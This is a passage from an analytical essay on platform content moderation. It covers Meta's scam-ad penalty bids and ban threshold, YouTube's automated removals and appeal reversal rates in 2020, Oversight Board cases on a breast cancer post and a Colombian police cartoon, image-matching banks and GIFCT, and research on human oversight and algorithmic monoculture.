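If Meta doubles the price for a suspected scammer, the scammer must pay $12 to beat an honest advertiser who offers $6. A scammer who expects to make $10 from the ad drops out. One who expects to make $15 stays, and Meta collects $12 instead of $6. Penalty bids therefore reduce the number of scam ads but tend to keep the scammers who take the most from their victims. An honest advertiser wrongly suspected of scamming also pays more, and because Meta doesn't remove the ad, the mistake would not appear in any count of wrongful removals.

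According to Stone, tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The fall in revenue is evidence against the view that Meta designed the scheme only to make money from fraud, although higher prices offset part of the loss.

Penalty bids also weaken the inference from the 95% rule, because an advertiser just below the threshold is charged a higher price rather than left alone. Suppose the higher price prevents half the harm a scammer does and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Replacing the penalty with a ban would then prevent only the other half of the harm if the advertiser is a scammer, and add nine-tenths of the cost of a wrongful ban if the advertiser is honest. A 95% threshold would then imply that the cost of a wrongful ban is about 11 times the harm done by an unpenalized scammer.

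### Meta's reply and the fall in reports

Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." A longer statement in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* adds that the documents focus on Meta's attempts to measure the problem and leave out much of what it did in response. Stone said the 10.1% estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to provide a corrected figure. He said that Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud, and that it then went ahead with that spending. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, and said that users, honest advertisers and Meta do not want scams on its platforms.

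His main evidence of progress was a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads worldwide over 18 months. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 by November. Meta removed 159 million over the full year, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). The 92% is another proactive rate, so it doesn't account for the scams that Meta missed.

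A fall in user reports could mean that there are fewer scams or that fewer people report them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but users whose reports are ignored or rejected may stop reporting both. Fakti.bg's *EC* cites a study by members of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, in which Meta rejected nearly 43% of reports of illegal ads.

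The penalty-bid tests may be better evidence. If Meta compared similar groups of users with and without the new prices, reluctance to report scams would affect both groups equally. Meta could answer more of the question by publishing the share of ad views that go to scams, measured on a random sample. Platformer notes that no platform publishes this figure, which also makes it hard to compare Meta with its competitors.

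### Lawsuits and the European Commission

In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing Reuters' reporting. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County, California, sued in May. Rhode Island later became the first US state to sue over scam ads, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* reports that the April and May complaints both accuse Meta of automatically scaling back anti-scam work when it was projected to cost too much revenue. Meta rejects the claims. In Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*, Stone says Rhode Island's attorney general refused to discuss the company's protections before suing.

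Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it difficult to hold platforms liable for scam ads in the US, because it generally protects them from liability for content that others provide. In March 2026, a federal judge in California allowed victims of a Chinese penny-stock fraud to proceed with claims against Meta, because its generative AI tools had allegedly helped to create the ads (The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints parts of the ruling). Meta argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance on that basis.

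The judge dismissed the case anyway in June because federal securities law barred the victims' state-law claims, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains. In March, he had dismissed a companion case under Section 230 because those plaintiffs argued only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Because of rulings like these, Meta loses little money when it misses a scammer.

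The European Union may fine Meta over scam ads. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual risk assessments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, which exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. The maximum would therefore be more than $12 billion, compared with the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scam ads.

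### Better software and more review

Part of the problem is poor alignment between Meta's written rules and their purpose. A more accurate classifier would give more scammers a score above 95%, so Meta would ban more of them without changing its threshold. But even a classifier that applied the rules perfectly would leave up the many scams they do not cover. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, including fake concert tickets and implausible discounts on designer goods, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

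James and Formella (2025), the attorneys general of New York and New Hampshire, blame weak oversight. They urged Meta to check its advertisers more thoroughly and have people review ads before they run. They wrote that if Meta couldn't find an effective process, it should stop running investment ads.

Meta's business in China shows that when human review happens matters as much as whether it happens. Meta sells most of its ads there through 11 large agencies. When its software flags an ad from one of them, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. This is meant to prevent wrongful removals, but staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Horwitz tested this by buying ads through resellers of agency accounts. His ads promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and reached over 20,000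 users. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut his flagged ads down immediately. The outcomes differed because of the account type, which supports the deployment explanation more than a general shortage of reviewers.

### Whose costs the system counted

China also comes close to a before-and-after test of management's choices. In 2024, Meta calculated that scams and other banned ads brought in about 19% of its Chinese ad revenue. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, disbanded it and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025, the share was back to about 16%. One document connected the pause to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

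Taiwan's regulators changed Meta's incentives by requiring it to verify every advertiser's identity and threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests, scam ads fell by up to 29% in markets with mandatory verification. Taiwan's government reports a much larger drop, 96% for investment scams, but it had also built its own AI system to scan ads and set up a portal for reporting them.

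Meta's auction automatically showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, so much of the harm moved there. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that advertisers Meta considers verified now provide 70% of its revenue.

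The objective therefore seems to have been badly specified for users, although it suited the company reasonably well. A lower ban threshold would catch more scammers, as the explanation based on a badly specified objective predicts, but Meta had little financial reason to adopt one. Governance is therefore the deeper cause, because the same company with much the same technology tolerated fewer scams when a regulator made them expensive. This conclusion depends on leaked documents that Meta considers unrepresentative, and it would be weaker if other documents showed that Meta kept the threshold high mainly to protect honest small businesses.

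Blackwell (2025), a researcher who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues more generally in *Content Moderation Futures* that business incentives undermine safety. She held six workshops with 33 moderation practitioners from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. A former Facebook product manager said that anything the company introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement. A data scientist at Google described a bias towards doing too little, because wrongful moderation is visible at once, while the damage from inaction appears later and is harder to measure. Another participant said that a scammer who has three days before enforcement will probably think the effort worthwhile.

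The workshop evidence consists of participants' opinions, which were not specifically about scam ads. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before most of the events in the Reuters documents. Blackwell recruited many industry participants through people she already knew, and most participants were Western, white and highly educated. Participants also disagreed about the remedy. One noted that Facebook had spent billions on moderation without clearly improving it, so money alone may not be enough.

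In the data scientist's account, a 95% threshold has a more innocent explanation, which is that managers may overlook costs they can't easily measure. This fits Meta in 2022, when the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" user experience problem, but less well by late 2024, when staff had estimated both the revenue from scams and the likely fines.

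## The withdrawal of human reviewers in spring 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic closed the offices where contract workers reviewed posts for YouTube, Facebook and other platforms. The companies said that privacy and legal constraints kept these workers from doing the job at home, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. The classifiers kept running with far fewer people to check them, so the episode is a rough natural experiment on human oversight. If human review keeps automated errors down, errors should have risen when the reviewers left and fallen when they came back.

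### YouTube's choice

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violating videos up. Or it could let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It chose the second. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

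In terms of the cost rule, YouTube decided that a missed violation was worse than a wrongful removal, at least for these subjects. It also reduced the harm of a wrongful removal, C_r, by assigning extra staff to appeals and by generally not issuing strikes for videos that software removed without human review, unless it was very confident of the violation. A lower C_r justifies a lower threshold, so the two decisions were consistent.

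The table shows YouTube's figures. Those for late 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Those for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, except the appeals figures, which come from MyJoyOnline. The last row, from Google (2022), covers a quarter long after reviewers had begun to return.

| Quarter | Removals | Appeals | Reinstatements | Appeals per 100 removals | Reversal rate |
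|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Q1 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | About 41,000 | 2.7 | 25% |
| Q2 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | About 161,000 | 2.9 | About 50% |
| Q3 2022 | 5.6 million | About 271,000 | About 29,000 | 4.8 | 11% |

(YouTube's post says that removals more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2020. These counts show a rise of 87%.)

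Removals nearly doubled, but reinstatements nearly quadrupled, and the extra removals seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones. YouTube received about 159,000 more appeals than in the first quarter and reinstated about 120,000 more videos. If the first 6.1 million removals would have led to the same appeals and outcomes as before, YouTube reversed its decision in 75% of the additional appeals. The worked example near the start would predict such a drop in accuracy.

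Even before the pandemic, software flagged most of the videos that YouTube removed. Its share rose from 90% in late 2019 (5.3 million of 5.9 million videos) to 95% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Human review changed more than detection did. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers find that millions of the videos flagged by software broke no rule. In spring 2020, the software could remove many flagged videos before anyone had looked at them.

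Appeals could replace only a small part of the reviewers' work. Nobody outside YouTube knows how many of the extra 5.3 million videos removed were ones that a reviewer would previously have cleared. If there were 2 million, the 161,000 reinstatements restored at most about 8% of them.

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). By the third quarter of 2022, the reversal rate was half its pre-pandemic level. This is consistent with the oversight explanation, but two years of changes to the software and the rules could also have caused the drop.

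### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook lost reviewers at the same time, and its removals rose in some categories and fell in others. In the second quarter of 2020 it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. The company blamed the shortage of reviewers. It relied heavily on people to judge such material, and its software used their decisions to help find copies, so fewer decisions left the software with fewer examples to match.

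The amount of hate speech Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million pieces of content in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second. Facebook attributed the increase to improvements in its detection software in several languages. Because the software changed while the reviewers were away, the hate speech figures are a poor measure of how losing human oversight affected moderation.

The loss of reviewers did not by itself determine which kind of error became more common. YouTube chose to let its software act alone, and wrongful removals increased. In the areas where Facebook still wanted a person to decide, it probably missed more violations, although removals could also have fallen because users posted less of the material. The oversight explanation correctly predicts that errors would rise in both cases, but the company's objective is also needed to explain which kind rose.

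Appeals on Facebook and Instagram fell sharply because the company could not always offer them, so many users who disagreed with a decision had no formal way to contest it. The drop is therefore little evidence of how accurate the moderation was. On YouTube, by contrast, the rise in appeals reflected more contested removals.

### The breast cancer post

The breast cancer picture from the first section, which a nudity classifier removed without human review, dates from this period. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the user posted it in October 2020 for "Pink October", a campaign for early diagnosis, and appealed the removal to Facebook, as Meta was then called. The company had said publicly that it could not always offer appeals during the pandemic and that not every appeal would reach a human reviewer.

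Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board selected the case on 1 December. It restored the post early that month, long after the campaign had ended. The user's own appeal had therefore not corrected the error. The Board could not establish whether no reviewer had looked at the appeal or a reviewer had repeated the classifier's mistake.

Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case, since both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. It also argued that only the outcome mattered, not whether a machine or a person had made the decision. The Board rejected both arguments. In January 2021 it found that the removal had broken Facebook's own rules, which expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. It also found that enforcement by automation alone, without adequate safeguards, was a disproportionate way to police adult nudity. The Board added that because the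 rules restrict female nipples and not male ones, inaccurate enforcement software is likely to burden women more.

The Board and Meta also disagreed about why the classifier had failed. The Board wrote that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in the picture. Meta replied that the software does take such text into account, but cannot exempt every image that contains it, because some people add the phrase to forbidden nudity to get it past the filter. It said the error occurred because posts about breast cancer are very rare compared with nudity that breaks the rules, so the model had learned little about them.

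Meta's explanation is plausible, but it weakens the company's statement, in the same reply, that it typically lets software remove content only when the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. If one in a thousand posts that a nudity classifier checks is about breast cancer, the classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. It could easily be more accurate than the reviewers on average while making a mistake that most of them would avoid by reading the title.

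The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, publish how many of them human reviewers reverse, and guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity decisions. Meta answered in February 2021 that reviewers already handled most appeals, except where the pandemic limited capacity, and that automation could also help recheck decisions. It later declined to guarantee human review. The Board noted this refusal in a later decision that overturned another removal, and repeated that human appeals were needed to reduce mistakes on breast cancer awareness content.

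The case is stronger evidence about how mistaken removals were corrected than about how the classifier detected violations. The classifier might well have removed the same picture in 2019, but the pandemic probably reduced the chance that a person would see the appeal in time.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 22% reversal rate of late 2019 could mean that appeals did not work or that most of the removals were right. Engadget drew the first conclusion because YouTube rejected the vast majority of appeals. A 50% rate could likewise mean that the appeals process corrects mistakes well or that the software makes many mistakes.

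Two things separate the reversal rate from the error rate. Only some users appeal, and they are not a random sample. And a reversal requires the second reviewer to recognise the mistake. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, b the share of rightly removed users who appeal, and s the chance that a reviewer recognises a mistake. If reviewers never reinstate a video that broke the rules, then:

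reversal rate = e·a·s / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

The table applies this to 10,000 removals. In every row, 2% of the rightly removed users appeal.

| | Wrong removals | Appeals by wrongly removed users | Appeals by others | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise 75% of mistakes | 2,000 | 160 | 160 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Reviewers recognise 25% of mistakes | 2,000 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 12.5% |
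| Half as many mistakes, but more of those users appeal | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 135 | 37.5% |

In the second row, the platform's reversal rate falls by two-thirds because its reviewers have got worse. In the third row, the platform makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but its reversal rate is the same. A company that published only the reversal rate in the last column could therefore claim an improvement when its reviewers had got worse, and could not show a reduction in mistakes.

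Reviewers are likely to share the classifier's mistakes when both depend on the same source. The classifier learned from earlier reviewers' labels, and the person who hears the appeal uses the same rulebook as those reviewers. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers the appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. This guards against one person's carelessness, but not against errors that occur because every reviewer was taught to read a rule too broadly.

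Whether users appeal depends on their patience, language and income from the post, and on what the platform tells them. Instagram's notice to the user in Brazil cited only Instagram's guidelines, which allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The exception for it was in Facebook's rules, which also applied on Instagram. Someone who followed the notice to Instagram's guidelines could reasonably have concluded that the removal was correct and given up.

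YouTube's appeals data for the second quarter of 2020 are consistent with a very wide range of wrongful removals. If every reinstatement was justified, at least 161,000 removals were wrong, or 1.4% of the total. If the 97% of removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total was about 5.6 million. The true number is probably well below 5.6 million, because people who know they posted spam have little reason to appeal, but the data don't show how far below. EU law now requires platforms to publish reversal data too, and those figures should be interpreted with the same caution.

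Random sampling avoids the bias that comes from who chooses to appeal, but not the problem of shared mistakes. YouTube already uses it to measure the opposite error, violating videos that stay up. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes this measure, the company's version of prevalence, which was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. Sampling removed videos in the same way would give an estimate of the share removed wrongly, as Meta's later precision figures do. The Board had asked Facebook for that kind of audit.

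### What else changed in 2020

Comparing YouTube's figures between quarters is an imperfect natural experiment. In the same weeks that YouTube sent reviewers home, it also changed the thresholds at which its software acted. Neither change was tested without the other, so the figures combine the effects of lost oversight and the software's new objective.

The kinds of video that YouTube removed also changed. Spam and misleading content fell from 52% of removals in late 2019 to 28% in the second quarter of 2020, and child safety became the most common reason. Spam removals stayed at a little over 3 million in each quarter, while all other removals rose from about 2.8 million to 8.2 million. If honest users appeal more successfully than spammers, this shift alone would raise the overall reversal rate, even if the software was as accurate as before within each category.

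People also behaved differently. Millions were at home with more time to upload videos, watch them and perhaps write appeals, and they were arguing about a new disease for which platforms were still writing rules. YouTube's removal totals depend on how many violating videos people upload, which the totals do not measure.

The data also have smaller problems. The first quarter of 2020 includes the last weeks of March, when YouTube had already begun to rely more on software, so the quarter does not entirely predate the change. Users have 30 days to appeal, so a reinstatement in one quarter may concern a removal in the previous one. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company corrected its appeals data in June 2020 because the earlier totals had included appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, and some videos that YouTube had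 wrongly counted as reinstated. The first row of the YouTube table uses the original figures, so its counts of appeals and reinstatements are probably a little too high.

These problems make it impossible to say how much of the increase came from the missing reviewers, but accuracy probably did fall. YouTube predicted that it would remove more harmless videos, said afterwards that it had, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

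### Whether reviewers can do the job

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* is the best-known argument against relying on mandatory human review, the obvious remedy if errors rise when reviewers leave. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to supervise the algorithms governments use. These policies assume that a person can tell when the software is wrong and will then overrule it. He argues that research suggests otherwise, because people often defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and add their own biases.

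Green also draws a more political conclusion from this. Requiring oversight that people often cannot provide does harm because it looks like a safeguard. An agency can adopt a flawed system by promising that someone will watch it, and when the system fails, the blame falls on the employee who approved its output rather than on the people who bought or designed it. Green would make the institution show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. He would also let the public review that case and reject it.

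Evidence that people defer to automated advice predates machine-learning moderation. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, some participants in a simulated flight task had help from a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report a problem, participants who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those who monitored the instruments unaided. Some also followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Psychologists call this automation bias. A moderator who has seconds per post and a classifier that is usually right is in a similar position, with the important difference that the flight task had a clear right answer.

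More encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family, including what the caller had said. A moderator who sees only the post and the classifier's decision has much less information for spotting a mistake.

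YouTube's figures also show that reviewers do not always defer to the software. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, and in spring 2020 they reversed half of the appealed removals. The figures cannot show whether reviewers disagreed with the software in the right cases.

A defender of human review can also argue that even poor reviewers can be useful. If software wrongly flags 1,000 harmless posts and reviewers recognise only 40% of them as harmless, the platform removes 600 instead of 1,000. But this benefit depends on the software staying the same. If having reviewers makes managers comfortable lowering the threshold for flagging, and the software then wrongly flags 2,000 posts, the platform wrongly removes 1,200 even with the same reviewers. Green's objection is strongest in this second case, while spring 2020 showed how bad the first can get with no reviewers at all.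 Green proposes that people stop assuming review works, not that they abolish it.

Platforms could test how much reviewers defer to the software by sending the same flagged posts to two groups of reviewers and showing the software's decision to only one group. They could then compare both groups' decisions with careful judgements made by people who have time and context. The difference between the groups would measure deference, and the mistakes common to both would measure how far reviewers share the software's errors. The test matters more now that Meta is replacing many of its reviewers with software, because the case for doing so depends on how good the reviewers were.

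Outsiders can't always tell whether a person took part in a moderation decision. In October 2025, YouTube creators complained that the company had rejected their appeals within about a minute, and suspected that software was deciding them. YouTube denied this. Users see the same rejection either way, and reversal rates don't measure how long anyone spent on a case.

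## The Colombian police cartoon and image-matching banks

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police but showed three officers with raised batons beating and kicking a person on the ground. Its Spanish text translates as "National Police – Republic of Colombia – Baton and Kick". Facebook's software removed the comment sixteen months later, when it had been viewed three times and no user had reported it.

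According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a matching bank for criminal organisations. The software then removed identical copies across the platform. When a user appealed the removal of a comment containing the cartoon, Meta upheld it, but under its rule against inciting violence. Meta found that the cartoon broke neither this rule nor the one on criminal organisations only after the Board selected the case. It restored the comment about a month after removing it.

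Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) won. The user in this case was presumably one of the five who lost. The successful appeals restored individual posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the resulting strikes and account restrictions.

Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the figure, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. If users appealed about as often as on YouTube in spring 2020, roughly three times per 100 removals, Meta removed around 7,000 posts. Appeal rates vary widely, so this is only a guess at the scale.

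Meta said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type, which should have kept the cartoon out. If each reviewer wrongly approved 5% of harmless candidates, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.25%. Reviewers who have the same training will make the same mistake more often than that. The Board did not explain in its decision whether two people misjudged the cartoon or the check failed in some other way.

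The second safeguard was an alert for banked images with many successful appeals. Meta's engineers received an alert around the time the user's comment disappeared, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it.

### What a match can show

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a small grid and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each square that isn't. With eight squares, the cartoon might become 10110010. A copy with a line of text added might become 10110110, which differs in one position. An unrelated photograph might become 01001011, which differs in six. If the software counts two or fewer differences as a match, it matches the altered copy but not the photograph.

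Real systems use longer hashes. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, produces 256-bit hashes, and its documentation suggests treating two images as a match when their hashes differ by at most 31 bits. A stricter limit would not have helped in Colombia, because an exact copy has an identical hash and matches at any limit.

A match therefore shows that two images look alike, but not that the banked image broke a rule or why someone posted the new one.

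The poster's intent hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, since no caption makes them acceptable. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, by contrast, allow users to report on, discuss or condemn these groups. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, a June 2025 decision, compares two Instagram posts containing the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis adopted. One showed a woman wearing a swastika necklace and a "Defend Europe" T-shirt with an assault rifle on it. The other showed drawings of the rune with a neutral account of its early history. Meta removed the first and left up the second, and the Board agreed with both decisions. Meta lets specialist teams judge this rune in context, but it treats a much larger group of symbols as violations by default.

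Appeals can supply some of the context that a hash lacks. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users explain why they had posted something. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about 80% of the users who appealed added an explanation, according to the Board's 2024 paper on automation. One in five said they were raising awareness, and one in three said they were joking. Some of these claims were surely excuses, but they give a reviewer something to check.

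The cartoon needed no such explanation. It broke no rule, so the mistake lay in the entry itself.

### How one entry repeats a mistake

If users post 100 copies of a wrongly banked image every day and the software removes them all, it makes 3,000 wrongful removals in 30 days. If 5% of the users appeal and 98% of those appeals succeed, reviewers restore 147 posts and the other 2,853 stay down.

Now suppose the platform suspends an entry once reviewers have decided ten appeals and at least eight have succeeded. At five appeals a day, it takes two days to collect ten. If reviewers take another day to decide them, the software makes 300 wrongful removals instead of 3,000. The platform can then restore all 300, because it knows which entry caused them.

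More generally, let m be the number of copies per day, a the share of users who appeal, n the number of appeals the rule requires, and d the days it takes to decide them and act on the result. Collecting n appeals takes n/(ma) days, and the software removes m posts on each day until the suspension:

wrongful removals = m × (n/(ma) + d) = n/a + md

Only the second term grows with the image's popularity, so delay causes most of the wrongful removals when an image goes viral. With 10,000 copies a day and the same one-day delay, the software wrongly removes 10,200 copies, 10,000 of them while the appeals are waiting.

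This rule would almost certainly have suspended the cartoon after its first ten decided appeals, and it would rarely suspend a correct entry. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals against a correct entry, and do so independently, the chance that eight of the first ten succeed is less than one in 500 million. But the rule can't help if nobody appeals, or if the reviewers make the same mistake that put the image in the bank.

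Errors also repeat when a violating image is missing from a bank, because the bank can't catch copies of it. In its 2024 paper, the Oversight Board described two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta banked the American image because of news reports. It did not bank the Indian image until the Board asked, and said this was because there had been no similar coverage. Private individuals seldom get news coverage, so under this approach they have to find and report each copy themselves.

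### Meta's changes since 2022

The Board made three recommendations about the banks. The table shows Meta's answers from November 2022 and the status Meta reports for each recommendation on its *Oversight Board recommendations* page, which it updated in June 2026.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that have many appeals and many reversals | Implement in part | Complete |
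| Limit the time between flagging an entry and deleting it | Implement in part | In progress |
| Publish error rates for bank entries under each policy | No action | No further updates |

"Complete" means that Meta finished what it had agreed to do, which may be less than the Board requested. The Board wanted public confirmation that reassessment was active for every bank that targets violations. Meta's formal reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, explains that this was difficult because no single team ran the banks. Alerts covered most of the banks, and some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Meta expected more teams to adopt it.

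Meta later made progress on the second recommendation. Its report on the second half of 2024 describes a new tool that detects when a banked image matches a large volume of harmless posts. The tool pauses enforcement against the image until staff have reviewed it, which they are expected to do within 36 hours. In the viral example above, an alert without this pause would have allowed another 15,000 wrongful removals during those 36 hours. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) adds that the tool covers everything in the company's banks for dangerous organisations, including symbols.

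Deleting an entry works less well for a symbol than for the cartoon. If 70% of the posts containing a symbol are harmless and the rest glorify a violent group, keeping the entry causes many wrongful removals, and deleting it lets the other 30% through. It may be better to keep the entry but send each match to a reviewer.

Meta refused the third recommendation, saying that figures for individual banks could cause confusion because matching is one step in a larger system and later steps may correct its errors. However, the Board had asked for figures by policy, not by bank. In the Colombian case, a later step corrected the error for 210 posts, but the bank continued to remove others.

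Meta has a point that a bank's error rate can mislead. Suppose a bank has 10,000 entries and one is wrong. If each correct entry matches one post a day and the wrong one matches 2,500, then 99.99% of the entries are correct but a fifth of the removals are mistakes. That is a reason to publish both figures, and the Board also asked for the volume of content affected. The platform-wide precision figures that Meta began publishing in 2025 are too broad to reveal a single bad entry. Without more detailed data, outsiders can't tell how often Meta's staff meet the 36-hour target or how many posts a wrong entry removes before the tool pauses it.

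### Banks shared between companies

A shared bank can spread one company's mistake to other companies' platforms. The best-known shared bank belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 and later opened to smaller companies. Its members exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. The database began with material linked to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and GIFCT later widened it to include other content, such as attackers' livestreams and manifestos.

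Member companies add the entries, and each decides what to do when a post matches. One may delete the post, while another sends it to a reviewer. Between 2016 and 2019, Facebook moved from sending matches to reviewers to deleting them. Small companies benefit most from sharing, because they could not build such a collection themselves, and a video like the one from Christchurch can reach many platforms within hours.

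Contesting an entry is harder than adding one. Members can flag entries they dispute, but a user can appeal only to the platform that removed the post. The user usually cannot tell that another company's decision caused the removal. If the appeal succeeds, the platform can restore the post without correcting the shared entry.

Outside checks are also limited. GIFCT publishes counts of its entries by type, which do not show how many are wrong. In 2021, the consultancy BSR published a human rights assessment that GIFCT had commissioned, but it examined GIFCT's policies and governance and did not measure an error rate. To check an entry, an auditor would need the original picture from the company that added it, because a hash does not contain the picture.

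In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), Evelyn Douek argues that this kind of cooperation can spread the largest companies' decisions across the internet and make it less clear who is responsible for them. She accepts some cooperation but wants much more transparency and accountability.

Under the suspension rule, companies could make fewer wrongful removals by sharing appeal results as well as hashes. Suppose ten companies each remove 20 copies of a harmless image a day, and 5% of users appeal. If each company waits for ten appeals of its own, with a one-day delay, they make 2,200 wrongful removals in total, compared with 400 if they pool their appeals. But their rules differ, so a post that one company restores may still violate another's policy. A pooled result might therefore be a better reason to review an entry than to delete it everywhere.

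### When many firms use one model

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many organisations using the same model. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 10% of people. If their mistakes are independent, one person in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If they all use the same model with the same threshold, one person in ten is. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases, so no firm would notice the difference by checking its own decisions.

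Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Picking on the Same Person* by comparing how often every model failed the same person with how often this would happen if the models erred independently. In the example, the first rate is 10,000 times the second. Training models on the same data reliably made their failures overlap more. When models for different tasks were built from the same general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

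Blurred photographs and ambiguous sentences are hard for any model, so some errors would overlap even if firms shared nothing. A ratio above one therefore does not prove that sharing caused the overlap. The experiments on shared training data are stronger evidence because they varied what the models shared.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. Every service failed on some of the same inputs, and when one service improved, it did so mostly on inputs that another already handled correctly. A better model can therefore raise average accuracy without much helping the people whom every system fails.

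Shared models can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that firms choosing among job candidates can make worse hires in total when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When firms judge separately, a good candidate whom one firm overlooks has another chance elsewhere.

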